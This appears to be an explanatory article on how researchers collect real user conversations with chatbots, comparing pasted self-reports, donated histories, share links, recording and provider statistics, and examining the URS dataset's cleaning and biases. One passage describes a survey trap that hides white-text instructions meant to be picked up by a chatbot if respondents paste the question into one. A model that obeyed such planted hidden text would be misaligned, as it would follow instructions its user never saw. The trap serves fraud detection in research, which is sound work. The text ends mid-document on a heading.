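# Collecting Real User Conversations with Language-Model Services: Self-Reported Logs, Data Quality and Coverage

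## What a real interaction is and how researchers obtain one

A large language model is a program that generates text in reply to text. Most people use one through a chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or ERNIE Bot. Researchers study conversations with chatbots to learn what users want, how they phrase their requests and how well the answers serve them. The companies that run the chatbots store nearly all of these conversations and publish very few, so outside researchers have built their own collections, mostly by asking users for past conversations or by recording new ones with their permission.

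### Services, turns and logs

A service is the product a person opens, and a model is the program that produces the text. One service may run several models, so someone who reports having "asked ChatGPT" has named the service but not the model. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) gathered ChatGPT histories from users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, dating from December 2022 to February 2026. Over that time the service moved from GPT-3.5 through GPT-4o to the GPT-5 family.

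A prompt is what the user sends. A turn is one prompt and the model's reply, and a conversation is the sequence of turns in one chat session. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) counts turns. Other researchers count each prompt and each reply as a separate message, which roughly doubles the figure for the same chat.

Researchers partly decide where a conversation ends, because people often raise unrelated subjects in one session or return to an old session weeks later with something new. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) draws on the ChatGPT and Gemini histories of 2,626 paid volunteers in the United States, who had sent more than 1.1 million prompts. It split the longer histories wherever consecutive prompts stopped sharing vocabulary, with an allowance for prompts too short to judge. This produced about 395,000 conversations, averaging a little under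 three prompts each. Karnam and colleagues left sessions whole and found an average of six turns per conversation. Because the two studies divided conversations differently, these averages are not evidence of a difference between the two groups of users.

A log is the stored record of an interaction. According to *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), almost every log contains the inputs and outputs in order, and most also contain metadata such as timestamps and model names. A chat that a user copies from the screen usually lacks this metadata.

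### What counts as real

Here, an interaction is real if someone used a service for their own purpose and would have done so without the study. Much of the material used to test language models does not meet this condition. Exam-style tests such as MMLU and C-Eval consist of questions on school and professional subjects. Annotators wrote material specifically for other tests, including the 80 questions in MT Bench and the 3,000 tasks in TencentLLMEval. Language models also generate synthetic prompts, such as the 1,388 cases in MT-Bench-101.

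Paid crowdworkers' conversations with chatbots are harder to classify as real or artificial, because a person is typing to a working chatbot. In *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, Suh and Chang (2026) trained a classifier to guess which of seven public collections a conversation came from. They gave it only the user's words, with telltale markers deleted. The classifier was right 53% of the time, compared with 14% expected by chance. It recognised 86% of the conversations from the one collection that crowdworkers had produced under task instructions, a far higher rate than for any other collection. Instructions and pay may not fully explain this, since the collections also differ in their dates and in the models people were talking to. Still, the result does not support treating commissioned chats as a sample of ordinary ones.

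A cheaper substitute is the simulated user, a language model that receives a goal and plays the person. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, took coding and writing conversations from WildChat, a public corpus recorded on a free chat site. They extracted each user's goal and had 24 simulators pursue the same goals with a fixed assistant. A language model then described how every user, real or simulated, had behaved: how they asked, what background they gave, how they reacted to answers. Sorting the descriptions into 500 clusters gave a distribution P for the real users and Q for the simulated ones. The gap between them is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

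JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), with M = ½(P + Q),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how poorly one distribution stands in for another. JS is zero when P and Q are identical. Two sets of real users with similar coding goals lay .028 apart. The closest simulator, Gemini 3.1 Pro, lay .246 from the real users. On writing the best figure was .411 against .020, and the simulator that achieved it had trained on WildChat itself.

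*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares simulated users with real ones in tasks where the user is a customer. Of the turns GPT-4o wrote as the customer, 1.0% were short, compared with 29.0% for humans, and 49.0% were polite, compared with 15.3% for humans. Simulators also tended to supply more specific information than people do, which makes the assistant's job easier than it would be in practice. Newer models may behave more like humans, but checking this still requires real conversations for comparison.

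### Why evaluators want real conversations

In *A User-Centric Multi-Intent Benchmark for Evaluating Large Language Models*, Wang, Mo and colleagues (2024) object that a test built from predefined tasks measures whether a model can do those tasks, but not whether anyone needs them done. They add that one ordinary goal can require several abilities at once. Somebody planning a trip needs a service that can plan, adapt to personal taste and query other systems, and that person cannot tell from separate scores for each ability which service to choose.

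Liu, Xie and Jiang (2026), in *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change*, compared about 6,000 climate questions that people had put to chatbots with about 3,000 from ClimaQA, a benchmark that language models had generated from textbooks. Looking up facts accounted for up to 60% of the benchmark's weight, roughly 40 percentage points more than among real users. The users more often wanted advice or help with a piece of writing, and they asked about policy and the energy transition, which the benchmark barely covered. The difference in what people wanted remained when Liu and colleagues compared only questions about atmospheric science, so the choice of topics does not account for it.

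One benchmark in one field cannot represent all testing, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that exam questions have the practical advantage of coming with an answer key. Real requests are open-ended and depend on context the evaluator may not have. Frequency is also only one reason to test something, since a rare question about a drug overdose may deserve more care than a common one about the order of a film series. Evaluators can learn from real conversations how common each need is and how people express it, then decide how much weight to give it.

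### Five routes to a real conversation

Researchers obtain real conversations, or figures based on them, in these ways:

- Pasted self-reports. A questionnaire asks people to copy past conversations into a form or to give a link to them, as Wang and colleagues did for their User Reported Scenarios dataset.
- Donated histories. The user downloads a complete archive of their chats and hands it over. The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people to a copy of their personal data, and Boeschoten, Ausloos and colleagues (2020), in *A framework for digital trace data collection through data donation*, built a general research method on that right two years before ChatGPT appeared.
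- Share links. Several services let a user create a public web address for a single conversation. Researchers gather the addresses and download what they find, which is how the makers of *ShareChat* (2025) assembled their dataset.
- Consented recording. A chat site or browser extension captures conversations with the user's agreement. WildChat came from such a site; ShareLM, which *MonitrLLM* (2026) describes, is a browser plugin through which users review and contribute their transcripts.
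- Provider statistics. A company classifies its own logs automatically and publishes the totals. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* reports on an analysis of 1.5 million conversations, and the regular series that OpenAI (2026) launched under the name Signals releases no message text at all.

Outside researchers can sometimes choose what a company analyzes in its logs. In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) at Stanford University wrote a set of categories, which Anthropic applied to 249,834 conversations from its Claude chatbot. The Stanford team received only descriptions and counts for clusters of conversations, so it had to test the categories on WildChat, whose conversations it could read.

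Figures from different companies are also hard to compare. *Where can AI be used?* (2026) compares studies by Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, which all sorted conversations using O*NET, the American catalogue of occupations and their tasks. But Anthropic reported results for individual tasks, Microsoft for broader work activities, and OpenAI for even broader ones.

### Where a collection can go wrong

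Survey researchers classify such problems using a framework called total survey error. *TED-On* (2019) explains that the framework separates errors of representation (who is missing) from errors of measurement (what is wrong with the answers). Boeschoten and colleagues extended it to donated data. For chatbot conversations, five points cover most of the problems.

Coverage is settled before anyone receives an invitation. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) counts messages from Free, Go, Plus and Pro accounts. It leaves out enterprise accounts and the coding product Codex, and OpenAI warns that business and technical uses are probably underrepresented. It also excludes users who say they are under 18 and users who have opted out of having their data used for training.

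Researchers also have to get people to participate. *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data* (Zhao, Magu and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of more than 900 German Facebook users in which about 80% were willing to donate their data, but only about a third of those, or roughly 27% of everyone asked, completed the process. People who trusted researchers were more likely to finish, so the donors differed from the rest in at least one respect. The work involved probably puts off others, because a donor may wait hours or days for a platform to prepare an archive and then has to come back to deal with it.

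Even willing participants may hold some conversations back. This distorts the data most when people submit individual chats. *ShareChat* acknowledges that users who publish a link probably pick exchanges they consider appropriate or valuable. Someone who asked a chatbot about a rash or a debt has little reason to publish a link to that conversation.

Fourth, participants can stage or misreport conversations. Someone short of examples can type a new conversation to fill the form, or name the wrong service. Recording has a milder version of this problem, since people may write differently when they know others will read their chats. Karnam and colleagues raise this objection to WildChat.

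Finally, researchers lose material when they delete duplicates, fragments, personal details and whatever their software fails to read. This cleaning usually removes more of some kinds of conversation than others. Providers also remove material. Anthropic excluded fewer than 5% of conversations from the Claude study because they broke its usage policies, so researchers cannot use the remaining data to measure how often people attempt forbidden things.

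### Quality and coverage are separate aims

The quality of a collection depends on whether each record is genuine, complete and usable, and its coverage on whether the records represent all the use the researcher wants to describe. Checking records one by one improves quality but can't make up for people who never took part. It can also reduce coverage, because the records that fail often come from a particular kind of use.

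*When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) started from 553 companion-chatbot transcripts donated by users, 496 from Character.AI and 57 from Replika. The researchers wanted conversations in which people spoke as themselves, so they removed role-play unconnected to the user's real identity and chats too short to analyse. This left 98 transcripts from Character.AI and 47 from Replika, reducing Character.AI's share from 90% to 68%. The filter makes sense for a study of how companions respond to vulnerable people, but anyone who used the filtered set to describe what people do on Character.AI would miss most of it.

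Entry rules can also exclude some kinds of users. Karnam and colleagues accepted only people with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity on ChatGPT, which gave them histories long enough to follow over time but excluded occasional users. Provider statistics, by contrast, cover an enormous number of users, but outsiders cannot open a record to check whether the classifier labeled it correctly.

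### One user, 300 conversations

Marta, an invented user, had 300 conversations in a year: 200 in ChatGPT on a personal account, 60 with an assistant inside a messaging app, and 40 in a tool provided by her employer. Her employer forbids copying anything out of the tool, and the messaging app has no public links. Marta made links to four of her ChatGPT conversations. In July she installed a recording extension on her laptop. She had 60 of her ChatGPT conversations on the laptop after that, and the other 140 either earlier or on her phone. She hasn't deleted any conversations.

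| Route | ChatGPT (200) | Messaging app (60) | Workplace tool (40) | Within reach, of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasted self-reports | 200 | 60 | 0 | 260 |
| Donated ChatGPT history | 200 | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Share links | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Consented recording, by extension | 60 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| OpenAI's published statistics | 200, as counts only | 0 | 0 | 200 |

Pasting has the widest reach, but a questionnaire that asks for five to ten conversations collects at most 3% of Marta's year, all of it chosen by her. A donation provides the text and dates of all 200 ChatGPT conversations. It could include the other 60 if the study also asked for her messaging data and the app's archive contained the assistant's chats. Otherwise the study misses them, which is why Roy Chowdhury and Garimella call theirs "a study of ChatGPT use, not of AI use". OpenAI could use the same 200 conversations for its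 statistics, or none of them if Marta had opted out of training. A free chat site like the one behind WildChat would have none of her conversations because she never visited it.

Suppose a researcher wants to know what share of Marta's conversations are for work. All 40 conversations in the employer's tool are for work, as are 30 of those in ChatGPT and 10 in the messaging app, so the true share is 80 out of 300, or 27%. A researcher who has only her donated ChatGPT history would calculate 30 out of 200, or 15%, even though every record in it is genuine and complete.

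## Questionnaires that ask users to paste in their conversations

The simplest way to obtain a past conversation is to ask the user for it. Wang and colleagues did this with a questionnaire in February 2024 to build the User Reported Scenarios (URS) dataset, which they presented that November at EMNLP, a conference on language technology. The first version of their paper had a slightly different title, *A User-Centric Benchmark for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2024).

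The same group had earlier surveyed chatbot users about their experience with the services and received 411 responses, which recorded what users remembered and thought. For URS, the researchers also wanted the conversations, because they planned to give the users' questions to other models and score the replies.

### How the URS questionnaire worked

Wang and colleagues offered the questionnaire in English and Chinese and distributed it on the social network X, on Moments (the feed where users of the Chinese app WeChat post to their contacts), and on Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Most of the data came through Prolific, where respondents received about £1.50 for ten minutes' work (£9 an hour). The researchers did not select people by age, country or any other attribute because they thought doing so could introduce bias.

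The form opened with a notice that the reported conversations "may be publicly released for research purposes". The researchers asked respondents to leave out personal information and said they would do a second check themselves. Respondents had to supply five to ten real cases. For each case they named the service, gave the complete conversation, chose their intent, and rated the task's difficulty and their satisfaction with the answer. The researchers recommended giving a share link, and respondents who pasted text instead had to follow a template of one question and one answer.

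Further questions covered age group, occupation, the services a person had used and how often. The survey software recorded location from the respondent's IP address, which is a rough guide because VPN users appear to be elsewhere. The form included an attention check, an instruction to select certain options, and the researchers discarded the responses of anyone who failed it. They then cleaned the remaining cases and extracted the first valid question from each conversation.

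The questionnaire asked which "large language model" the person had used, but many of the answers, such as ChatGPT and New Bing, are services, so the satisfaction ratings can't always be reliably matched to a specific model. In early 2024, for example, a dissatisfied ChatGPT user could have been using GPT-3.5 or, with a paid account, GPT-4.

### What the questionnaire yielded

The finished dataset has 1,846 cases, 1,014 in English and 832 in Chinese. They come from 712 people in 23 countries and involve 15 services. The first version of the paper sorted the cases into seven intents, and the revised version keeps six. The counts below are from the first version, with the discarded intent in the last row before the total.

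| Intent | What it covers | English | Chinese | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual question answering | Quick access to a fact | 374 | 199 | 573 |
| Solving professional problems | Specialist questions, including mathematics, engineering and medicine | 166 | 334 | 500 |
| Text assistant | Summarising, translating, editing or writing text | 81 | 43 | 124 |
| Asking for advice | Personal or professional decisions and plans | 175 | 94 | 269 |
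| Seeking creativity | Ideas and inspiration | 121 | 72 | 193 |
| Leisure | Games, films, music and other entertainment | 83 | 76 | 159 |
| Use through an API (later dropped) | Research on models, using software instead of a chat window | 14 | 14 | 28 |
| Total | | 1,014 | 832 | 1,846 |

Dropping the API category makes sense for a study of ordinary use, because two of its examples look like researchers testing a model. One told the model to add six numbers without any tools, and the other asked it to judge whether a review of a skin lotion was positive. The project's public repository, which Alice1998 maintains under the title *User-Centric Evaluation of LLMs*, still lists all seven intents, so anyone using the data has to check which version of the categories they have.

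Professional problems make up 40% of the Chinese cases but only 16% of the English ones, while factual questions make up 24% of the Chinese cases and 37% of the English ones. This gap may reflect who received the questionnaire rather than a general difference between Chinese and English speakers. Posts on WeChat Moments reach the contacts of whoever shares them, and the people sharing this questionnaire were presumably academics and their friends. The Chinese examples in the repository fit that explanation. One person asked why large language models now all use a "decoder-only" design, another asked how a protein from the tobacco mosaic virus enters a plant's chloroplasts, and a third wanted the table of contents of the "watermelon book", the nickname of a well-known Chinese textbook on machine learning. The maintainers picked these examples, so they don't establish who the respondents were,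 but they are a reason not to treat the Chinese half as a sample of Chinese users in general.

The conversations also reflect the month in which they were collected. One respondent had asked for help with a WeChat message wishing their boss a happy Year of the Dragon, which began on 10 February 2024. When a questionnaire runs for a few weeks and respondents submit recent cases, the sample will reflect what they happened to need in those weeks.

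### Fewer cases than requested

The 712 respondents were each asked for five to ten cases, but the dataset contains an average of 2.6 per respondent. The total is 52% of the 3,560 cases it would contain if everyone had supplied the minimum and the researchers had kept them all.

Either respondents submitted too few cases or the cleaning removed many of them. A respondent who gave up after two cases probably submitted the two that were easiest to find. If everyone submitted five and the researchers rejected half, a large share of what people paste into such forms is unusable. Neither the paper nor the repository gives the number of cases submitted, so readers cannot calculate the rejection rate.

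A table in the paper's appendix counts cases by service, with totals of 993 in English and 994 in Chinese. The Chinese total is 162 higher than the number of Chinese cases in the dataset. If the table describes the data before cleaning, the researchers removed at least 16% of the Chinese cases. But according to its caption, the table describes the finished dataset, and the English total is lower than the number of English cases, so the mismatch may have some other cause.

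### Time, pay and the length of questions

With ten minutes in total, a respondent has two minutes per case for five cases or one minute per case for ten, and the background questions reduce that further. For each case, the respondent has to find an old conversation, copy it or create a link, pick the service and the intent, and give two ratings. The fee is 30 pence per case for five cases and 15 pence per case for ten.

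This arrangement favours short conversations. Suppose that half of a respondent's chats are short and take one minute each to report, while the other half are long and take four. Reporting five chats drawn evenly from both kinds would take about twelve and a half minutes, while reporting four short chats and one long one would take eight. A respondent who keeps to the ten minutes would therefore report one long chat in five, although long chats make up half of their use. Any form that pays a fixed sum and makes people copy each conversation by hand gives them a reason to choose short ones.

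The questions in URS are short, with a mean length of 29.65 tokens (the word fragments that models process), or a little over twenty English words. Wang and colleagues treat this brevity as a feature of real use and remark that people express complex needs in few words. They may be right, since many people type to a chatbot as they would to a search engine. But the time limit would also lead to short questions, so the mean length isn't enough to tell which explanation is correct. A researcher would need the same respondents' complete histories to do that.

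The template probably added to the effect. It consisted of a single question and a single answer, so someone with a fifteen-turn conversation had to ignore the format, shorten the text or make a link. The cleaning then reduced each conversation to an opening question. Wang and colleagues recognise that this causes problems when they score models, because a model that responds to a vague request by asking what the user needs can appear to fail if the evaluation stops after one turn.

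Higher pay would not necessarily stop people from favouring short conversations. Karnam and colleagues paid $5 for a complete ChatGPT history of at least 100 conversations, far less per conversation than URS paid. But exporting a history takes the same effort whether its chats are long or short, so their donors gained nothing by favouring short ones.

### Choosing an intent from a list

The person who typed a prompt is the best judge of what they wanted from it. "Meals to make with chicken and cabbage", for example, could be a request for facts, advice or ideas, and anyone else would have to guess which. One strength of the questionnaire is that respondents label their own conversations, which gives information that chat logs alone lack.

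Wang and colleagues wrote the list of intents before collecting any cases. They based it on earlier work, including categories that other researchers had derived for Microsoft's New Bing: finding information, solving problems, learning, creating content and leisure. The form also offered "Others", but no respondent used it to propose a valid new category, and the researchers conclude that their list is generally comprehensive.

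The evidence supports a narrower conclusion, that respondents could find a category for everything they submitted. The categories are broad, and respondents were working against the clock. Choosing an existing category takes a click, while proposing a new one takes thought and typing. The examples show how loosely the categories can be interpreted. Creating travel plans counts as asking for advice, but a list of tourist destinations in Chengdu counts as leisure. Seeking creativity includes both "How to get rich" and a question about what to make of the view that AI will put most people out of work.

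Some uses don't clearly fit any category. A person who talks to a companion character every evening might choose leisure, or advice, which is defined to include personal counselling. A researcher counting the categories would find no sign of companionship, even though URS includes cases from Character.AI, a service built around such characters. An open question, such as "What did you want from this conversation?", would have shown how people describe their purposes. But it would have taken longer to answer, and somebody would have had to sort the replies, reintroducing some of the guesswork that self-labelling avoids.

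### What respondents leave out when they expect publication

The notice at the top of the URS form was necessary because people have a right to know that strangers may read their chats, but it also gave them reasons to hold things back. A respondent with a conversation about a divorce could delete the names and addresses before pasting it, or choose a different conversation.

When respondents edit a conversation before pasting it in, the question may lose the details that made it hard to answer, and a reader cannot see that anything is missing. If they withhold the whole conversation, its topic becomes rarer in the collection. Share links make withholding more likely because they show the conversation as it took place, and the respondent cannot edit it first.

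Help with text may be the most underreported use, at 124 of the 1,846 cases (6.7%). A request to improve an email normally includes the email, which makes the case long to copy and often reveals something about a third person or an employer. The time limit and the notice would both discourage people from reporting it. This is a conjecture, because the dataset doesn't record which cases respondents considered but left out, but it would be a mistake to cite 6.7% as the share of chatbot use that involves writing.

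### The argument for an independent collection

Wang and colleagues compare URS with AlignBench and WildBench, two benchmarks that are each built from the logs of a single source. AlignBench uses questions put to the Chinese service ChatGLM, and WildBench uses conversations with ChatGPT. They argue that such logs are biased because some people cannot access certain services and those with a choice use different services for different needs. A company's own logs don't show what its users use other services for. The researchers add that they have no ties to any of the services, and so no product to favour.

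Researchers can use a questionnaire to ask people which services they use for which purposes, which no single company's log can show. But URS is less varied than its figure of 15 services suggests, because about four in five of the reports that name a service name ChatGPT. For studying what people do on ChatGPT itself, a random sample of OpenAI's logs would be better, because it would include conversations that users forgot or preferred to keep to themselves.

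Wang and colleagues admit that recruiting mainly through Prolific does not give a random sample of chatbot users, and that their respondents may not resemble typical users or the world's population. They still argue that URS is closer to real use than datasets that people wrote for the purpose, models generated or a single company supplied. Their argument is convincing for written and generated questions, since they at least asked respondents to report things they had actually done. They give reasons why URS is also closer to real use than company logs, but they did not measure this.

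The decision to accept every respondent doesn't help balance the sample either. It avoids one kind of interference, but the make-up of the sample then depends on who uses Prolific or happens to see a post, so a researcher who wants a balanced group usually has to intervene.

### Other studies that used pasted cases

A few months before URS, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Users’ Dissatisfaction with ChatGPT Responses*, asked people for conversations that went wrong. They first read 59 papers on the failings of language models and grouped the complaints into seven categories, among them misunderstanding the user's intent, inaccurate information and refusing to answer. Then 107 users submitted 307 ChatGPT conversations, marked the replies that had disappointed them, picked the reasons from the list and described what they remembered. This produced 511 unsatisfactory replies.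 The most common complaint was that ChatGPT had misunderstood what the user wanted, but users rated inaccuracy as the most serious. Even when users tried to fix the problems, 72% remained unresolved.

Selecting cases this way is reasonable for studying failures. Respondents could explain why a reply was bad, which a log does not record, and a random sample would have included many conversations with nothing wrong in them. However, the sample cannot be used to estimate how often ChatGPT disappoints people, because every case was chosen for containing a disappointment. It probably also undercounts inaccuracy, since users could not report false answers they did not notice.

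*Beyond Fluent Responses* (2026), a study of how to detect dissatisfaction from what users write, uses the English part of this collection, which has 107 conversations (the original study also had 107 participants) and 824 user messages. The researchers labelled a message as dissatisfied if it came straight after a reply that the user had marked as bad, which gave 17.8% of the messages. The label therefore describes the previous reply, and a user who simply moved on to the next question still counts as dissatisfied. Because there were so few conversations, the researchers used five different random splits into training and test data. The study dates from November 2026 but relies on ChatGPT conversations from 2023, which suggests that conversations rated by the users themselves are scarce.

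The largest of these collections comes from *The AI Gap* (Bassignana, Cercas Curry and Hovy, 2025), which examined whether people of different socioeconomic status use chatbots differently. *The AI Gap* surveyed 1,000 native English speakers through Prolific, nearly all in Britain and the United States, and collected 6,482 prompts.

| Collection | What respondents had to supply | People | Records | Records per person |
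|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | ChatGPT conversations with a disappointing reply | 107 | 307 conversations | 2.9 |
| URS | Five to ten cases from any service | 712 | 1,846 cases, after cleaning | 2.6 |
| Bassignana and colleagues | The last ten prompts, without replies | 1,000 | 6,482 prompts | 6.5 |

Bassignana and colleagues collected prompts differently from URS. They asked for the last ten questions or requests. If respondents follow this instruction, they have less freedom to choose than if they are asked for "real use cases". The researchers preferred text copied directly from the chat. People who used chatbots daily or almost daily had to give at least five prompts, and everyone earned a bonus for each additional one. Respondents did not need to copy replies or label each prompt. The higher yield could come from the bonus, the minimum or the lighter task, but we cannot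 tell from the comparison which mattered most.

The researchers developed this form through three trial runs with 20, 20 and 79 people. After the trials, they introduced the five-prompt minimum and replaced "prompts" with "questions or requests" because it was clearer. Two main rounds followed, with 501 and 380 respondents. The five groups add up to 1,000, so the published total evidently includes people who answered earlier versions of the form. The first main round brought in too many people who placed themselves in the middle of a ten-step ladder of social position, so the second recruited only people who placed themselves near the bottom or the top, a kind of intervention that Wang and colleagues avoided.

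Leaving out the replies saved time but made some prompts impossible to interpret. One prompt was, in full, "I don't have peas and carrots", presumably an answer to a suggested recipe. Evaluators could not use it to test a model without the rest of the conversation.

The questionnaire let Bassignana and colleagues link the text to the person who wrote it. It asked 17 questions about background, including education, parents' occupations and hobbies, and fewer than 2.5% of respondents gave answers on gender, ethnicity or age that conflicted with their Prolific profiles. The researchers used this information to show that prompts from people who placed themselves low on the ladder averaged 27.0 words, compared with 18.4 for those near the top. When the subject was money, people low on the ladder asked how to reduce a debt, while people high on it asked when to buy a house. The researchers also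 write in their summary that people of lower status greet and thank the chatbot more often, but the difference, 6.3% of prompts against 4.3%, was not statistically significant.

The average prompt lengths are similar to the average in URS, so both forms collected short prompts. Since everyone in *The AI Gap* worked under the same general terms, the form alone is unlikely to explain the gap between the groups. Respondents also shared some private matters, including depression, social anxiety and the dangers of an ectopic pregnancy. The form had told them that any published data would be anonymous and that nobody would connect their prompts with their Prolific accounts. People seem willing to share some sensitive questions on these terms, but the study cannot show how many more they withheld.

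### The risk of invented prompts

Paying a bonus for each prompt gives respondents a reason to invent prompts as well as to report real ones. Bassignana and colleagues warn that respondents may have had a chatbot generate ten examples instead of looking up their own. Their form said that someone would check the responses by hand, but a checker cannot tell whether a respondent really asked a chatbot "What wine with red tuna belly" or made it up for the survey.

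Another of their example prompts may have been copied from somebody else's survey. It asks which features of a class "make you feel most supported and valued as an LGBTQ+ student". The question is addressed to a student, so it reads as if a respondent had pasted it into a chatbot to get an answer. If so, the prompt is real, but it reflects the paid work of people who fill in surveys. The researchers placed it in a group of prompts about inclusivity, which they describe as distinctive of upper-class respondents.

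*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) matched people's ChatGPT histories with records of the tasks they had completed on Prolific. It found that few submissions involved AI help and that a small number of people accounted for much of it. These submissions were "routinely approved", according to the paper's full title, so the researchers who had commissioned the tasks generally paid for them.

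This offers limited reassurance for studies that rely on pasted conversations. The analysis covers 408 people who donated their ChatGPT history, then returned months later and uploaded their Prolific records. Anyone who regularly cheated with ChatGPT had good reason to drop out along the way. The finding also covers Prolific tasks in general, whereas a form that requires five old prompts creates an unusual temptation to stage new ones, because respondents may have deleted theirs or never had five. Matching the two sets of records could test for this directly, since a conversation that began while the respondent was filling in the form was probably staged. But matching requires timestamps, which pasted text lacks.

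## Manual checks on reported conversations

Wang and colleagues cleaned the URS reports in five steps. They dropped respondents who failed an anchor question, checked the format of each case, deleted repeats by the same person, cut each conversation down to its first valid question, and had a third party review the cases by hand. They published no rejection counts, so readers can only infer the effect of each step from how it works.

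### The anchor question

The anchor question was the form's attention check, meant to catch people who click through without reading. Wang and colleagues labelled any response that failed it "malicious feedback" and discarded the whole response, so a genuine user who skimmed that one instruction would lose all five to ten conversations. The question does not catch respondents who read the instructions carefully but make up their conversations.

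Some surveys include more traps. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) listed a nonexistent tool called Nexis among real ones and failed anyone who claimed to have used it. The researchers also ended each open question with an instruction to mention Nexis, in small white text that people would not see but a chatbot would receive if someone copied the question into it. They disabled copying and pasting as well.

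A study that asks for pasted chats has to allow pasting, but it could use the other two traps. The white text might expose a respondent who copied the request for real cases into ChatGPT and submitted the output, but it would not expose one who opened a new chat and typed their own question.

### Format and duplicates

Checking pasted text against the question-and-answer template finds empty fields, missing replies and stray text. It can't confirm which service produced a reply, since a ChatGPT answer reported as ERNIE Bot's would also fit the template. The check may also have removed genuine chats that didn't fit, such as long conversations or questions about a photograph.

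Wang and colleagues looked for duplicates only within each person's submissions. This check catches a respondent who pastes the same case several times to reach the minimum of five, but misses one who responds from two accounts. It rightly keeps identical questions from different people, because two people who ask how to improve their English both have that need.

Larger-scale filters for repeated text can remove a lot of data. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) searched WildChat for users who repeatedly sent the same 120-character stretches, removing 5,777 accounts as scripted and keeping 92,557. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) filtered a later WildChat release for repeated seven-word sequences, which cut 1,016,665 English conversations to 247,830. Much of what was removed probably came from automated use. But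 such a filter cannot distinguish a script from a request that many people happen to word the same way, and researchers measuring how common each request is need the repeats. It also misses staged conversations that someone typed only once.

### Keeping only the first question

Extracting the first valid question removes greetings and false starts. It also makes testing easier, because any model can answer an opening question, whereas a user's fifth prompt responds to something one particular model wrote. Wang and colleagues had a good reason to do this, since they were testing ten models.

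Keeping only the first prompt of each conversation would discard 83% of the prompts in the ChatGPT histories that Karnam and colleagues collected, which contain 138,231 conversations and 825,672 turns. In 18.3% of all turns, the user was following a direction that ChatGPT had proposed. First prompts cannot show this behaviour, because ChatGPT has not proposed anything yet.

Some harms develop only over many turns. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) modelled how users and chatbots amplify each other's false beliefs, using 390,447 messages from 19 people, an average of more than 20,000 each. Reading only the first question of each conversation would reveal very little of that process.

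A question also loses meaning when researchers separate it from what the user said on other days. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, took 15,555 health conversations from donated ChatGPT histories and had another company's model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, rate the safety of the replies twice. In the first round, the model received up to five turns of the conversation. In the second, it also received a profile of the user drawn from earlier conversations, including facts such as chronic conditions and family situation. About one in five conversations were rated high-risk in the first round, and adding the profile raised that share by 13 to 17 percentage points. Fitness advice was rated among the safest at first, but among the riskiest once the model's input included the user's conditions.

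The judge was a language model, not a doctor. The second round also explicitly asked whether the advice was safe for that specific user, and this new instruction may account for part of the rise. Even so, about one in four conversations that first seemed safe seemed unsafe in the second round. An evaluator who has only a URS question cannot make this comparison, because the dataset has no earlier conversations.

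### The third-party review

The reviewers checked conversations for quality, harmlessness and personal information. These checks can conflict with the aim of recording ordinary use. The standard for quality, for example, depends on what the data are for. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), which trained models on WildChat, treated unclear or ambiguous prompts as low quality and left out conversations of more than ten turns. It also excluded users with more than 100 conversations as probably automated, but Karnam and colleagues deliberately recruited people with histories that long.

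The URS reviewers evidently accepted short and vague prompts, since "Funny birthday message" is among the published examples. They could remove nonsense and replies that did not match the question. Without a list of rejected cases, nobody else can tell how many odd but genuine requests they also removed.

A later selection by hand changed the mix of cases considerably. To score the models, Wang and colleagues used 1,024 "human-examined" cases from the full set of 1,846. Professional problems make up about 39% of this selection, compared with 27% of the full dataset. The published scores suggest that the share rose because most of the English cases were dropped. The combined averages match the separate English and Chinese averages if the selection kept nearly all the Chinese cases but only about one in five English ones. English would then have fallen from 55% of the cases to about a fifth.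 Readers who take "human-examined" to mean only that someone removed the bad cases would miss this change.

Checking for personal information protects respondents and the people they write about. A reviewer can spot a name or phone number fairly easily but may overlook a rare illness and a small town that together identify someone. Karnam and colleagues refused to collect the file with users' profile details and still warned that the conversations could reveal who the users were. Removing identifying details also makes some answers harder to judge, because an illness that helps identify a person may be what makes the model's advice dangerous.

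The harmlessness check removes material that safety researchers particularly want to see, such as requests for dangerous instructions or conversations with people in crisis. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators* reports that the public release of the later WildChat collection leaves out 1.54 million toxic conversations, about a third of the total, and keeps the other 3.20 million. URS probably lost a much smaller share, because its respondents chose what to submit and knew that strangers might read it.

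Other researchers make similar exclusions when selecting conversations. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) dropped WildChat conversations tagged as adversarial, explicit or unclassifiable. *Beyond the Final Prompt* (2026), which measured how earlier turns affect a model's answers, left out requests involving self-harm, dangerous wrongdoing and high-stakes medical, legal or financial matters. These exclusions and its other entry rules left 544 of the 1,477 conversations from its commercial source. According to the paper, the rules reduced privacy risks and the need for specialists to check the ratings.

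The check in URS is defensible because Wang and colleagues released the data under an open licence, so anyone can download them and train a model on them. But harmful conversations can also be kept. LMSYS's *ToxicChat* (2023) turned real users' toxic prompts into a test for moderation software, although it too kept only the first round of each conversation. *sharetrawl*, a collection of 244,484 conversations from public share links, keeps most harmful material and requires researchers to apply for access, which the maintainers approve manually. Its classifiers flagged 6.15% of the conversations they scored. A project that must delete harmful cases could at least publish how many it deleted and on what subjects.

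### Why staged conversations pass

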